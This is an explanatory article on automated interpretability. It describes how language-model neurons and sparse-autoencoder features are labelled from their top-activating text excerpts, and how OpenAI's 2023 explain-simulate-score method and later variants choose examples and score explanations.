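# How Neurons and Features in Language Models Are Explained from Their Top-Activating Examples

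## What is a neuron explanation, and why build it from the strongest examples?

A neuron explanation is a short description in ordinary words, usually a phrase or a sentence, of what a single unit inside a language model responds to. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, give "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples. Researchers used to write these descriptions by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write one for every neuron of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Much of the later work uses the same method. Researchers find the pieces of text on which the unit is most active, show them to a language model, and ask it to describe the pattern. This field is called automated interpretability.

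### From text to the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may be split into three or four. Given any text, the model assigns each token in its fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and there is one at every token position.

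Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately, and this is where the neurons are. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the block, without its bias terms, in a form that amounts to

$$n_u = g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u \, w^{\text{out}}_u$$

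Here $x$ is the residual stream as it enters the block, and $u$ runs over the neurons. Neuron $u$ compares $x$ with its input weights $w^{\text{in}}_u$, and the function $g$ maps negative results to zero or close to it. The result, $n_u$, is the neuron's activation on that token, so a text of 64 tokens gives 64 activations for each neuron. When the activation is high, people say the neuron fires, and the block adds a large multiple of the neuron's output weights $w^{\text{out}}_u$ to the residual stream.

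Neurons are a natural place to start because $g$ acts on each coordinate separately. Ferrando and colleagues explain that this makes a single coordinate more likely to mean something on its own than in a purely linear network, where one could rotate the coordinates freely without changing the output.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a token with a higher logit gets a higher probability. Since every block only adds to the stream, each neuron has a direct effect on the logits, which one can estimate by multiplying $w^{\text{out}}_u$ by the unembedding matrix. Neuronpedia's explanation method relies on this estimate.

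### Neurons with several meanings, and features

Many neurons fit no short description. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports a search for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms, such as "prime factors", that mean something different from their parts.

The search found neurons for "social security", among others. But on a much wider body of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences, some of which seem to have activated them more strongly than "social security" did. A list of such a neuron's strongest examples could therefore omit "social security" altogether. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic.

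The usual explanation for neurons that respond to more than one property of text is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) develops in very small networks. A layer may have to represent far more properties than it has neurons. If each property is rare, the network can represent them with overlapping directions that interfere only somewhat. Because there are more properties than neurons, the average neuron must then respond to more than one.

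Mixed neurons do not by themselves show that a network uses superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that properties with fully separate directions still produce mixed neurons when those directions don't line up with the neuron axes, and that polysemantic units also appear in networks with capacity to spare. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Some of the mixing may have a simpler explanation. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, observe that a neuron active for both the "lender" and "riverside" senses of "bank" may be responding to the word form. In models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, they found that the same word with different meanings had a stronger effect than different words with the same meaning.

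If a property lies along a direction that cuts across many neurons, it makes sense to look for the direction. Two kinds of small add-on network do this, sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Both have the form

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $h$ is a vector of activations from the language model, $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero, and $z$ is much longer than $h$. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. Training rewards an accurate output and, through a penalty or a hard limit, keeps the number of nonzero entries small. The hope is that a network with many slots, allowed to use only a few at a time, will give each slot one describable job.

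A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the activations it receives from one place in the model, while a transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP block's output from the block's input.

In both, a feature's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when it fires, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ determines what it then contributes. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a feature in GPT-2 small for which the tokens with the strongest direct effect were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for European surnames, mostly Polish.

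They also inspected 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which network each feature came from. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable, a difference too small to rank the two. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoders with an added linear shortcut from input to output have a clearer advantage on automated scores.

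Features are meant to be easier to describe than neurons, and often are, but the training objective does not guarantee it. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18–36% of sparse autoencoder features still blend word senses. Shi and colleagues prefer the word "latent" for the entries of $z$, because the learned directions can give a good reconstruction without being the ones the model uses.

### Subject, explainer and simulator

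The procedure of Bills and colleagues uses language models in three roles. The subject model is the one under study, in their case GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. The explainer reads evidence about one unit and writes an explanation, which the simulator then tests. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator.

The researchers run a large collection of text through the subject model and record the unit's activation on every token. They give excerpts with high activations to the explainer, which responds with a phrase or sentence. The simulator then receives that explanation and some text, without the recorded activations, and predicts the unit's activation on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) note in *Automated Interpretability* that the subject model is typically small, while the explainer and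 simulator are large.

The same scheme works for features, since a feature also has one activation per token. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies the explaining step to crosscoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that span several layers or models. The explainer, GPT-4o, gets the ten tokens with the highest activations and fifteen with none, each with five tokens of context on either side. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the explainer but changes the test. It mostly uses a scoring model to make yes-or-no judgments about whether a text activates the feature, which takes less compute than predicting a number for every token.

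Neuron explanations are automated because language models have too many neurons for people to explain by hand. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 in all (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*). A person who spent five minutes on each neuron would need 25,600 hours, and GPT-2 XL is tiny by present standards.

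Feature collections are larger still. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that publishes features with their activations and explanations, lets users search over 50 million features and other vectors. Paulo and colleagues estimate that explaining a million features with their setup costs $200. At that rate, explaining 50 million would cost about $10,000.

### What an explanation claims

Suppose the explainer writes "legal clauses". The most natural reading is that the unit fires on legal clauses. Read strictly, this means that it fires on all legal clauses and on nothing else, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests explanations in that strict sense. The phrase could also mean that the model uses the unit to handle legal clauses, so that changing the unit's activation would change what the model does with them. The same paper tests this causal reading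 separately.

Either of the two claims can be true without the other because they concern different weights. A neuron's input weights determine when it fires and its output weights determine what it adds, so a single phrase may not fit both. OpenAI acknowledged this limit when it released the GPT-2 explanations, which describe a neuron's behaviour only as a function of the input text. Its example was a neuron that activates on periods. Such a neuron might be raising the odds that the next word starts with a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences, and "fires on periods" would be true in either case.

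In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a real feature with this kind of split. It fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but amplifying it shifted the model's output towards war. The two themes make sense together (trade war, bidding war, culture war), but someone who saw only the activating texts would probably have described the feature as "business competition".

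Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues report a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. It activates where a word about reputation is likely to come next, so an explainer would have to work out much of what the model computed to make that prediction in order to describe those inputs.

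Which claim matters depends on how the explanation will be used. Someone who wants to know whether a text contains a certain topic needs the input claim to be true. Someone who wants to steer the model by turning a feature up needs the output claim to be true. Top-activating examples are direct evidence only for the input claim. OpenAI's 2023 prompt contains only this kind of evidence, while Neuronpedia's 2025 method adds the tokens that follow each peak activation and the tokens whose logits the feature raises.

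### Why the strongest examples

Most units are inactive on most text. Li, You and colleagues (2022) measured this in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, using models whose function $g$ is ReLU, which turns every negative value into exactly zero. In T5-Base, one of these models, only 3.0% of MLP activations were nonzero on average, and the percentage was lower in larger models. GPT-2 uses a smoother function that seldom gives an exact zero, so the percentage doesn't apply to it directly, but Atkinson and Feucht describe rare activation as a practical obstacle in the OpenAI work too.

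Features are inactive even more often than neurons, by design. In the sparse autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues studied, fewer than 60 features are active at a time, out of as many as 131,000. They put the share of relevant contexts that activate a given feature at under 0.01%. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand sets of ten random excerpts would include one that activates the feature, so the explainer would nearly always be given ten unrelated texts.

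Even a large corpus can contain few or no examples that activate a given feature. Across 10 million tokens, 15% of the features in the 131,000-feature autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. This was partly because the corpus differed from the autoencoder's training data. On text closer to that data, only 1% never fired.

Sorting excerpts by activation is an easy way to guarantee that the explainer sees some on which the unit fired, if there are any. It also puts first the excerpts where the response is least likely to be noise or interference. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues got better explanations from highly activating excerpts than from random ones.

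Researchers were already explaining units from their strongest examples before 2023. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, traces automatic descriptions of units to vision research from 2017 and 2022. One of the 2022 systems, MILAN, described a vision neuron from the image regions that activated it. In language research, Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite studies from 2018, 2019 and 2021 that interpreted units through their maximally activating inputs. From 2023, a language model could read the examples and write the description for any unit, without a list of candidate concepts fixed in advance.

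When Paulo and colleagues varied the sample, they found that explanations written from the top examples alone were often concise, specific and accurate about those examples, but failed to cover the other texts on which the feature fired. Sampling evenly across all levels of activation could instead produce explanations too broad to mean much.

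## How are the top ten examples chosen?

After recording a unit's activation on every token of a corpus, researchers rank the excerpts by their highest activation. Then they remove duplicates, keep the first ten or so, and trim each one to a window of text around its peak token, the token with the highest activation. Research groups do nearly every step differently, and the differences affect what the explainer reads.

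### An invented feature

Suppose a feature fires on "New" when "York" comes next. One of its excerpts contains the words "a flight to New York", with activations of 0, 0, 0.75, 7.5 and 1.5 on the five tokens. The 7.5 on "New" is the feature's highest activation in the corpus.

The model reads from left to right, so the activation on "New" cannot depend on "York". The feature must be responding to "New" after words that make "York" a likely continuation, such as "flight to".

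These are the feature's 14 highest excerpts, all invented:

| Rank | Text around the peak | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a flight to New York | 7.5 |
| 2 | drove from Boston to New York | 7.2 |
| 3–7 | sent from our office in New York (newsletter footer, five copies) | 6.9 |
| 8 | the mayor of New York | 6.6 |
| 9 | born in Brooklyn, New York | 6.5 |
| 10 | the Yankees returned to New York | 6.3 |
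| 11 | a law firm based in New York | 6.1 |
| 12 | the subway in New York | 6.0 |
| 13 | her first winter in New York | 5.8 |
| 14 | a gallery in downtown New York | 5.7 |

Removing the four surplus copies of the footer leaves ten different excerpts.

### From a corpus to a ranked list

The size of the corpus determines how extreme the top examples are. For one feature, Neuronpedia lists a corpus of 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 3.1 million tokens, from a text collection called SlimPajama. For another feature, whose top logits include "sampling" and "sampled", it lists the same amount of text from OpenWebText. This second feature fires on 0.031% of tokens, or about 975 tokens in its corpus, so the top ten are roughly 1% of the tokens it fires on. A feature that fires less than once in 315,000 tokens would probably have fewer than ten examples in a corpus of this size.

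Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, used a much larger corpus of 88.7 million sentences, or 2.3 billion tokens. Because they worried that the very highest activations would be outliers, they sampled at random from the 1,000 highest-activating sentences for each feature. Relative to corpus size, 1,000 sentences from 2.3 billion tokens is about seven times more selective than ten excerpts from 3.1 million tokens. "Top-activating" can therefore mean quite different things in two papers, even if their corpora contain the same kind of text.

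GPT-2 XL's neurons produce about 1.2 trillion activations on a corpus of 3.8 million tokens. A program doesn't need to store them all, because it can keep a running list of the excerpts with the highest activations for each unit and discard the rest.

The computing time is harder to avoid. At $1 per GPU-hour, Puri and colleagues put the cost of finding the top examples at $32 per thousand features for a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. Neurons cost $0.77 per thousand, because a single run through the corpus covered every layer of the model, while their autoencoder code handled one layer at a time.

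For comparison, *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that writing the explanations with GPT-4o-mini costs about $0.20 per thousand features. With a corpus as large as the one in *FADE*, finding the top examples can therefore cost far more than writing the explanations. Researchers can avoid most of this cost by reusing the examples that Neuronpedia has already stored, as Boggust and colleagues did.

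Once the activations exist, each excerpt needs a single score. If excerpt $d$ has activations $a_1(d), \dots, a_L(d)$ on its $L$ tokens, the usual score is

$$s(d) = \max_{i} \, a_i(d)$$

Ranking excerpts by their maximum activation suits units that fire rarely. With the mean instead, a single activation of 7.5 in a 128-token excerpt would add only 0.06 to the score. An address list with ten activations of 2 would score 0.16 and rank higher, although the feature responds to it much more weakly.

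If individual tokens were ranked, an excerpt that mentions New York five times could take five of the ten places. Ranking whole excerpts by their highest activation gives that excerpt one place, however often the feature fires on it.

Ranking excerpts by their maximum activation lets one odd token put an excerpt at the top, so it matters which tokens count. Boggust and colleagues, for example, ignore the marker at the beginning of each sequence when they compute activations for scoring. The maximum also misses large negative activations, which some kinds of neuron can have. To include these, Puri and colleagues rank by absolute value when they choose texts for testing explanations, but they use the ordinary maximum when they choose examples for the explainer.

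### Removing copies

Web text contains a lot of copied material, such as footers, licence notices and press releases. Excerpts with the same tokens in the same order have the same activations, so copies rank next to each other. A text that makes up a tiny fraction of the corpus can therefore fill much of the top-ten list.

If duplicates weren't removed, the top ten in the invented example would include all five copies of the footer, and the top five would include three. An explainer given the footer in half of its examples might write "newsletter contact details". Even if it still identified "New York", the duplicates would have excluded the excerpts ranked 11 to 14, which provide some of the evidence that the feature isn't about newsletters.

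The simplest remedy is to compare excerpts as strings and drop exact matches. This works for the footer if every copy begins and ends at the same point, but copies in a corpus often don't. For a feature about record-breaking, Neuronpedia displays two top examples with the same activation, 39.86. Both show the same passage about a Guinness World Record attempt, but one begins a few words earlier and the other ends a few words later, so an exact comparison would keep both.

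*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a somewhat looser rule. To check Neuronpedia's explanations before training a model on them, the researchers gave a judge model each explanation and the feature's top examples. They ranked the examples by maximum activation, merged snippets that differed only in case or whitespace, and kept up to 12. This rule would merge a footer in capitals with the same footer in ordinary type, but not the two Guinness excerpts as displayed, because they contain different words.

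Cutting excerpts down before comparing them makes duplicates easier to catch. Meng and colleagues compare snippets that extend up to 18 tokens on either side of the peak, rather than whole excerpts. If two copies of a passage start at different points but both include enough text around the peak, cutting them first produces identical snippets, so even an exact comparison catches the duplicate.

Before running the model, Puri and colleagues split their corpus into sentences and deleted the duplicates. Copies of a footer would be split at the same points, so the extras would be found and deleted wherever they occurred. The researchers also removed the shortest and longest sentences and those made up only of numbers or special characters. This filtering removes much of the evidence for a feature that responds to bare numbers. Splitting the corpus does the same for a feature that depends on the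 previous sentence, because the model reads each sentence alone.

A stricter rule could merge any excerpts that share a long run of words. That would catch the Guinness pair, but it could also hide what a unit does. If a feature fires only on one fixed licence notice, its top examples should look nearly identical. An explainer given only one of them, alone or with weaker examples, has less evidence that the notice is the whole pattern. A sensible compromise might be to remove the copies but tell the explainer how many there were.

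### Cutting the window

Most methods show the explainer only part of the text around the peak. Words after the peak cannot have caused the activation, but they may still help the explainer. In the invented example, "York" shows what the model was probably predicting when it reached "New". An explainer that saw only "a flight to New" would have to guess.

A wide window takes more compute to process and gives the explainer more irrelevant words, but a narrow one may exclude the text that made the feature fire. If a feature fired on "New" only in texts that had named an airline 40 tokens earlier, Meng and colleagues' snippets would show "New York" in every example and the airline in none. The explainer would probably write "New York", with no evidence that this was too broad.

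The position of the window matters as well as its width. OpenAI's original procedure used whole excerpts of 64 tokens, so the peak could fall anywhere, including on the last token, with no text after it. Neuronpedia's version also uses a window of up to 64 tokens, but centres it on the peak.

### The settings in use

Secondary accounts disagree about how OpenAI chose its examples in 2023. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 examples and used the top 20 to generate explanations. Lee and colleagues say OpenAI used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens and kept the five with the highest activation on a single token. The second account is more credible because Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's own code as their baseline. Puri and colleagues also give five as the number of examples. The disagreement about corpus size matters less because, at 64 tokens per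 excerpt, the two figures come to 3.2 and 3.8 million tokens.

Using ten examples is common but not standard. Boggust and colleagues use the top ten for their own method, which writes explanations in a small pattern language instead of free-form sentences. For the two older methods they compare it with, they follow Neuronpedia's implementations, which use five examples for one and twenty for the other. The settings page for *np_max-act-logits*, Neuronpedia's logit-based method, sets the number of top logits to ten and the window around the peak to 24 tokens, but doesn't specify how many examples the explainer receives.

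| Method | Text searched | Examples used | Text shown per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original, as described by Lee and colleagues | 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens | 5 | the whole excerpt |
| Neuronpedia's version of OpenAI's method | Neuronpedia's stored examples | 5 | up to 64 tokens |
| Neuronpedia's version of Paulo and colleagues' method | Neuronpedia's stored examples | 20 | up to 32 tokens |
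| Boggust and colleagues' pattern language | Neuronpedia's stored examples | 10 | up to 32 tokens |
| Neuronpedia's logit-based method | Neuronpedia's stored examples | not specified | 24 tokens |
| Meng and colleagues' check of explanations | Neuronpedia's stored examples | up to 12, without duplicates | up to 37 tokens |
| Puri and colleagues | 88.7 million sentences, without duplicates | 5, 15 or 50, from the top 1,000 | the whole sentence |

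### How many examples are enough?

OpenAI's prompt left limited room for more examples. Lee and colleagues found that it averaged 2,338 tokens, including its worked demonstrations, while most of the models they used could accept only about 4,096. They pointed out that a more compact format would leave space for more or longer excerpts. Current explainers can accept far more text, so the number of examples now depends on whether extra ones improve the explanation enough to justify a longer prompt.

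Puri and colleagues tested this with 5, 15 and 50 examples per unit. They drew 1,000 random neurons and 1,000 random autoencoder features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B and scored the explanations on several measures. Clarity is high if new texts written to fit the explanation activate the unit more than ordinary texts do. Responsiveness is high if existing texts that fit the explanation activate the unit more than ordinary texts do, and purity is high if few other texts activate it strongly. The best possible score on each measure is 1.

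| Units and measure | 5 examples | 15 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons: clarity | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Neurons: responsiveness | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Neurons: purity | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Features: clarity | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Features: responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Features: purity | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Every score rises slightly with the number of examples, but Puri and colleagues don't consider the gains substantial. Going from 5 to 50 examples increased the average length of the example text from 333 to 2,507 tokens and raised the clarity of feature explanations by 0.04. Adding 20 worked demonstrations to a prompt that had none raised clarity by twice as much, from 0.53 to 0.61. A fourth measure, which tests whether increasing the unit's activation makes the model produce the described concept, hardly changed with the number of examples.

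These results may not carry over to a strict top five or top ten. Puri and colleagues sampled from the top 1,000, so their 5 examples came from the same range of activations as their 50. In an ordinary ranked list, going from 5 examples to 50 also brings in weaker activations.

Boggust and colleagues' results don't settle the matter either. On GPT-2 features, the method that used twenty examples had a clarity of 0.70 and the one that used five had 0.45, but the methods also differ in window length and in how they present the activations. The format may well account for most of the gap.

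Extra examples should help when a small sample might miss one of a unit's patterns. Suppose one in ten of a unit's strong excerpts shows a second pattern, and researchers sample these excerpts at random. The probability that $k$ examples include the second pattern at least once is then $1 - 0.9^k$, which is 41% for five examples, 65% for ten, 88% for twenty and over 99% for fifty. The explainer may still miss a pattern that appears only once, and two samples of the same size can lead to different explanations. If all the strong excerpts show the same pattern, as they do for the invented "New York" feature, five different examples should be nearly as good as fifty. The small average gains in *FADE* would fit this account if most units either have one dominant pattern or are too mixed for any number of examples to help, but the averages alone can't confirm it.

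## How does the OpenAI token-activation-pair method work?

The procedure that Bills and colleagues published in May 2023 has three steps: explain, simulate and score. Its name comes from the first step, in which the explainer's prompt lists each token beside its activation, written as a number.

### The explainer's prompt

The prompt opens with instructions, which *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) reproduces. They describe a neuron as something that "looks for some particular thing in a short document". The explainer must summarise that thing in one sentence, without listing example words. Activations run from 0 to 10, and a higher number means a stronger match.

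Worked examples follow, each with a list of tokens, their activations and a finished explanation. In one, "affecting" has an activation of 6, "warm" has 2 and the tokens around them have 0, and the explanation is "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'". The new unit is number 4 in the reproduced prompt, so three worked examples come before it.

Then come the new unit's own excerpts. Each one sits between a start marker and an end marker, with one token per line, then a tab, then the activation. Raw activations would be awkward here because units differ in their range, so OpenAI's code converts each activation $a$ to a whole number:

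$$\tilde a = \left\lfloor 10 \cdot \frac{\max(0, a)}{a_{\max}} \right\rfloor$$

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and $a_{\max}$ is the unit's highest activation in the excerpts shown. Activations below a tenth of the maximum, including negative ones, become 0.

The invented "New York" feature had activations of 0, 0, 0.75, 7.5 and 1.5 on the words "a flight to New York". With 7.5 as the maximum, the explainer receives:

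```
a	0
flight	0
to	1
New	10
York	2
```

If the explainer gets five excerpts without duplicates, as in OpenAI's original setup, their peak activations of 7.5, 7.2, 6.9, 6.6 and 6.5 become 10, 9, 9, 8 and 8. Because every unit's strongest activation becomes 10, the explainer cannot distinguish a unit that fires strongly from one that barely fires.

When a unit is usually inactive, most tokens in a 64-token excerpt have an activation of zero. If fewer than a fifth of the scaled activations are above zero, the code therefore adds a second list that leaves out the zeros. For this excerpt, the second list would contain only "to", "New" and "York" with their activations. This list makes the active tokens easy to find, while the full list supplies the context.

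The prompt ends mid-sentence with "the main thing this neuron does is find", and the explainer completes it. This wording keeps the answer short and steers it towards a description of the input. For the "New York" feature, it encourages an answer like "references to New York", or perhaps "the word 'New' in place names". An exact description would be "'New' where 'York' is likely to come next". The list contains the evidence for this, since "York" is on the line below the peak, but the instructions don't direct the explainer to look there. Bills and colleagues experimented with what they call next token explanations, but the standard prompt has no instruction to write one.

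### Predicting the activations

The simulator gets the explanation and a new list of tokens, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. It also gets worked examples that begin with "unknown" for the first few tokens and then switch to real numbers, which makes a number a plausible continuation at any point in the list.

In OpenAI's original version, the simulator doesn't write its predictions out. Instead, the code reads its next-token probabilities at the position of each "unknown". It keeps the probabilities of the numbers 0 to 10 and takes their weighted average:

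$$s_t = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{10} k \, p_t(k)}{\sum_{k=0}^{10} p_t(k)}$$

Here $p_t(k)$ is the probability the simulator assigns to the number $k$ for token $t$. If it assigns 0.5 to 8, 0.3 to 10 and 0.2 to 0, the predicted activation is 7. A single run predicts the activations for the whole excerpt, and an early mistake can't affect later predictions because the simulator's predictions are never included in its input.

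The shortcut only works if the simulator's provider reveals those probabilities. In 2023 OpenAI's public API returned them for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4, which is why *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses GPT-4 to write explanations and GPT-3.5 to simulate. Other researchers instead have the simulator write a whole number beside every token. Scores from different simulators are not directly comparable, since a better simulator can get a higher score from the same explanation.

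Writing the numbers out also uses many tokens. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, measured its own version in July 2024. Simulating five excerpts took about 24,000 prompt tokens and 1,600 output tokens, while writing the explanation took fewer than 1,000 prompt tokens and 30 output tokens.

In the tabular format, a line break in the text can merge with the one that ends a row, and OpenAI's code then records a prediction of 0 for that token. A unit that fires on line breaks may therefore get a low score even if its explanation is correct.

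### Turning predictions into a score

The simulation score is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the real activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $s_t$:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages over all the tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and a score near 0 means that they are no help.

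Suppose the scoring text is "a flight to New York" again, with scaled activations of 0, 0, 1, 10 and 2. A simulator might make these predictions from three different explanations:

| Explanation | a | flight | to | New | York | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New" where "York" is likely to come next | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.99 |
| references to New York | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.74 |
| air travel | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.34 |

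To get the second score, we first subtract each list's average from its numbers. The real activations average 2.6, which leaves −2.6, −2.6, −1.6, 7.4 and −0.6. The predictions average 3.2, which leaves −3.2, −3.2, −3.2, 4.8 and 4.8. Multiplying each real difference by the matching predicted one and adding the products gives 54.4. The squared differences add up to 71.2 for the real activations and 76.8 for the predictions. The score is 54.4 divided by the square root of 71.2 × 76.8, which is 0.74.

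"References to New York" loses points only because the simulator predicts that "York" will activate the feature as much as "New" does. Someone who wanted to know what the feature is about might still find it a good label. The score also ignores scale, so it would still be 0.74 if the simulator had predicted 4 and 4 instead of 8 and 8.

A score may be low because the unit has no short description, the explainer missed the pattern, or the simulator applied a good description badly. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* gives an example in which the explainer missed the pattern. A unit fired on several kinds of expression in LaTeX, a typesetting language, but GPT-4 saw only a few examples and described the unit as responding to mathematical symbols and markup. As a result, the simulated activations did not match the real ones.

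### Strong excerpts and random excerpts

The score depends heavily on which texts the simulator has to predict. A random sample is the natural way to test a claim about a unit's general behaviour, but it works poorly for units that rarely fire unless the sample is very large.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* follows OpenAI's protocol, using ten scoring excerpts of 64 tokens each, or 640 tokens in total. A feature that fires on 0.031% of tokens, like the "sampling" feature on Neuronpedia, would fire on an average of 0.2 tokens in a random sample of that size. About four in five such samples would contain no activation, so the correlation would be undefined.

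The researchers took the 20 text fragments that activated each unit most strongly and gave five of them to the explainer. They scored the explanation on another five strong fragments and five random ones, a method called top-and-random scoring. They drew the random fragments only from those in which the unit's activation varied, and skipped any unit with fewer than 20 such fragments among the 50,000 they searched.

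Top-and-random scoring ensures that there are large activations to predict, but it makes the predictions easier. The top excerpts have large activations and the random ones mostly have small ones, so an explanation can earn a fair score just by distinguishing the two groups. To check this, the researchers scored their explanations again on random excerpts alone. The scores were much lower, as Bills and colleagues had also found. Features from sparse autoencoders still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers, which suggests that their advantage did not come from the choice of excerpts.

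Neither sample exposes overly broad explanations well. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Given the explanation "the word 'stop'", a simulator would predict a high activation on every "stop". This would lower the score much only if the excerpts included "stop" in other contexts, such as "bus stop", and ten excerpts seldom will. Leo Gao, one of Bills's colleagues, found a "don't stop" neuron in GPT-2 XL and was also the first in the group to notice that the explanations tended to be too broad.

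### Replacing the neuron

Correlation treats all tokens alike, whether or not the neuron's activation there makes any difference to the model's output. A second measure, ablation scoring, replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and checks how much the model's next-token predictions change. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x))\big]}$$

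Here $m(x)$ is the model's next-token probabilities at each position of text $x$. The neuron's activations are the simulated ones, $s(x)$, in the numerator and all equal $\mu$, the neuron's average activation, in the denominator. AvgJSD is the average over positions of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over texts.

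If the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, the score is 1. If they change the output as much as the constant average does, the score is 0, and if they change it more, the score is negative. For example, if the constant average changes the output by 0.010 and the simulated activations change it by 0.006, the score is 1 − 0.006/0.010 = 0.4.

Unlike correlation, ablation scoring is sensitive to scale. The simulator's numbers run from 0 to 10 and must be converted to the neuron's units before they can replace its activations. The larger drawback is the extra computation, since the subject model has to run again with altered activations for each neuron. Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found tracked the ablation score reasonably well.

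Ablation scoring tests an explanation only through the activations it predicts, so it doesn't test causal claims about the neuron. For example, the explanation "fires on periods" could get a perfect ablation score without describing what effect the neuron has.

With any automatic score, the explainer and simulator might share a kind of code that lets an explanation predict activations without making sense to a person. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI checked for this by asking people to compare explanations, and that people preferred those with higher scores.

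### The results in 2023

Most of the explanations scored poorly. OpenAI found explanations that scored at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of those in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI says that such an explanation covers most of the neuron's behaviour on the examples that activate it most strongly, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports that even explanations with high scores often made wrong predictions.

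Scores were lower in later layers, and most of the 1,000 best-scoring neurons that Lee and colleagues listed were in early layers. Scores also dropped sharply as the subject model got larger, which is a problem because the method is meant to be used eventually on the largest models. OpenAI suggests that this drop may occur because later layers are harder to explain.

More capable explainers also got higher scores on average, but GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those written by people. Larger simulators did better too, but didn't reach human performance. Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4, so these comparisons don't show how well a current explainer would do. If a neuron has no short description, though, a better explainer won't find one.

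OpenAI also tested a much simpler predictor, a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation for each vocabulary token and predicts that average whenever the token appears, whatever the context. If the table predicts a neuron's activations well, the neuron probably responds to particular tokens and little else. OpenAI's code repository links to a collection of neurons that the ordinary explanations describe well but token-based ones do not, which suggests that these neurons' activations depend on context.

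The published activations contain a small error. In August 2023 OpenAI announced that it had run the GPT-2 models with an optimised version of the function $g$ instead of the original. In GPT-2 small, half of the activations were off by no more than 0.009, and one in a hundred by more than 0.084. The model behaved very similarly with either version.

### Revising explanations and searching for directions

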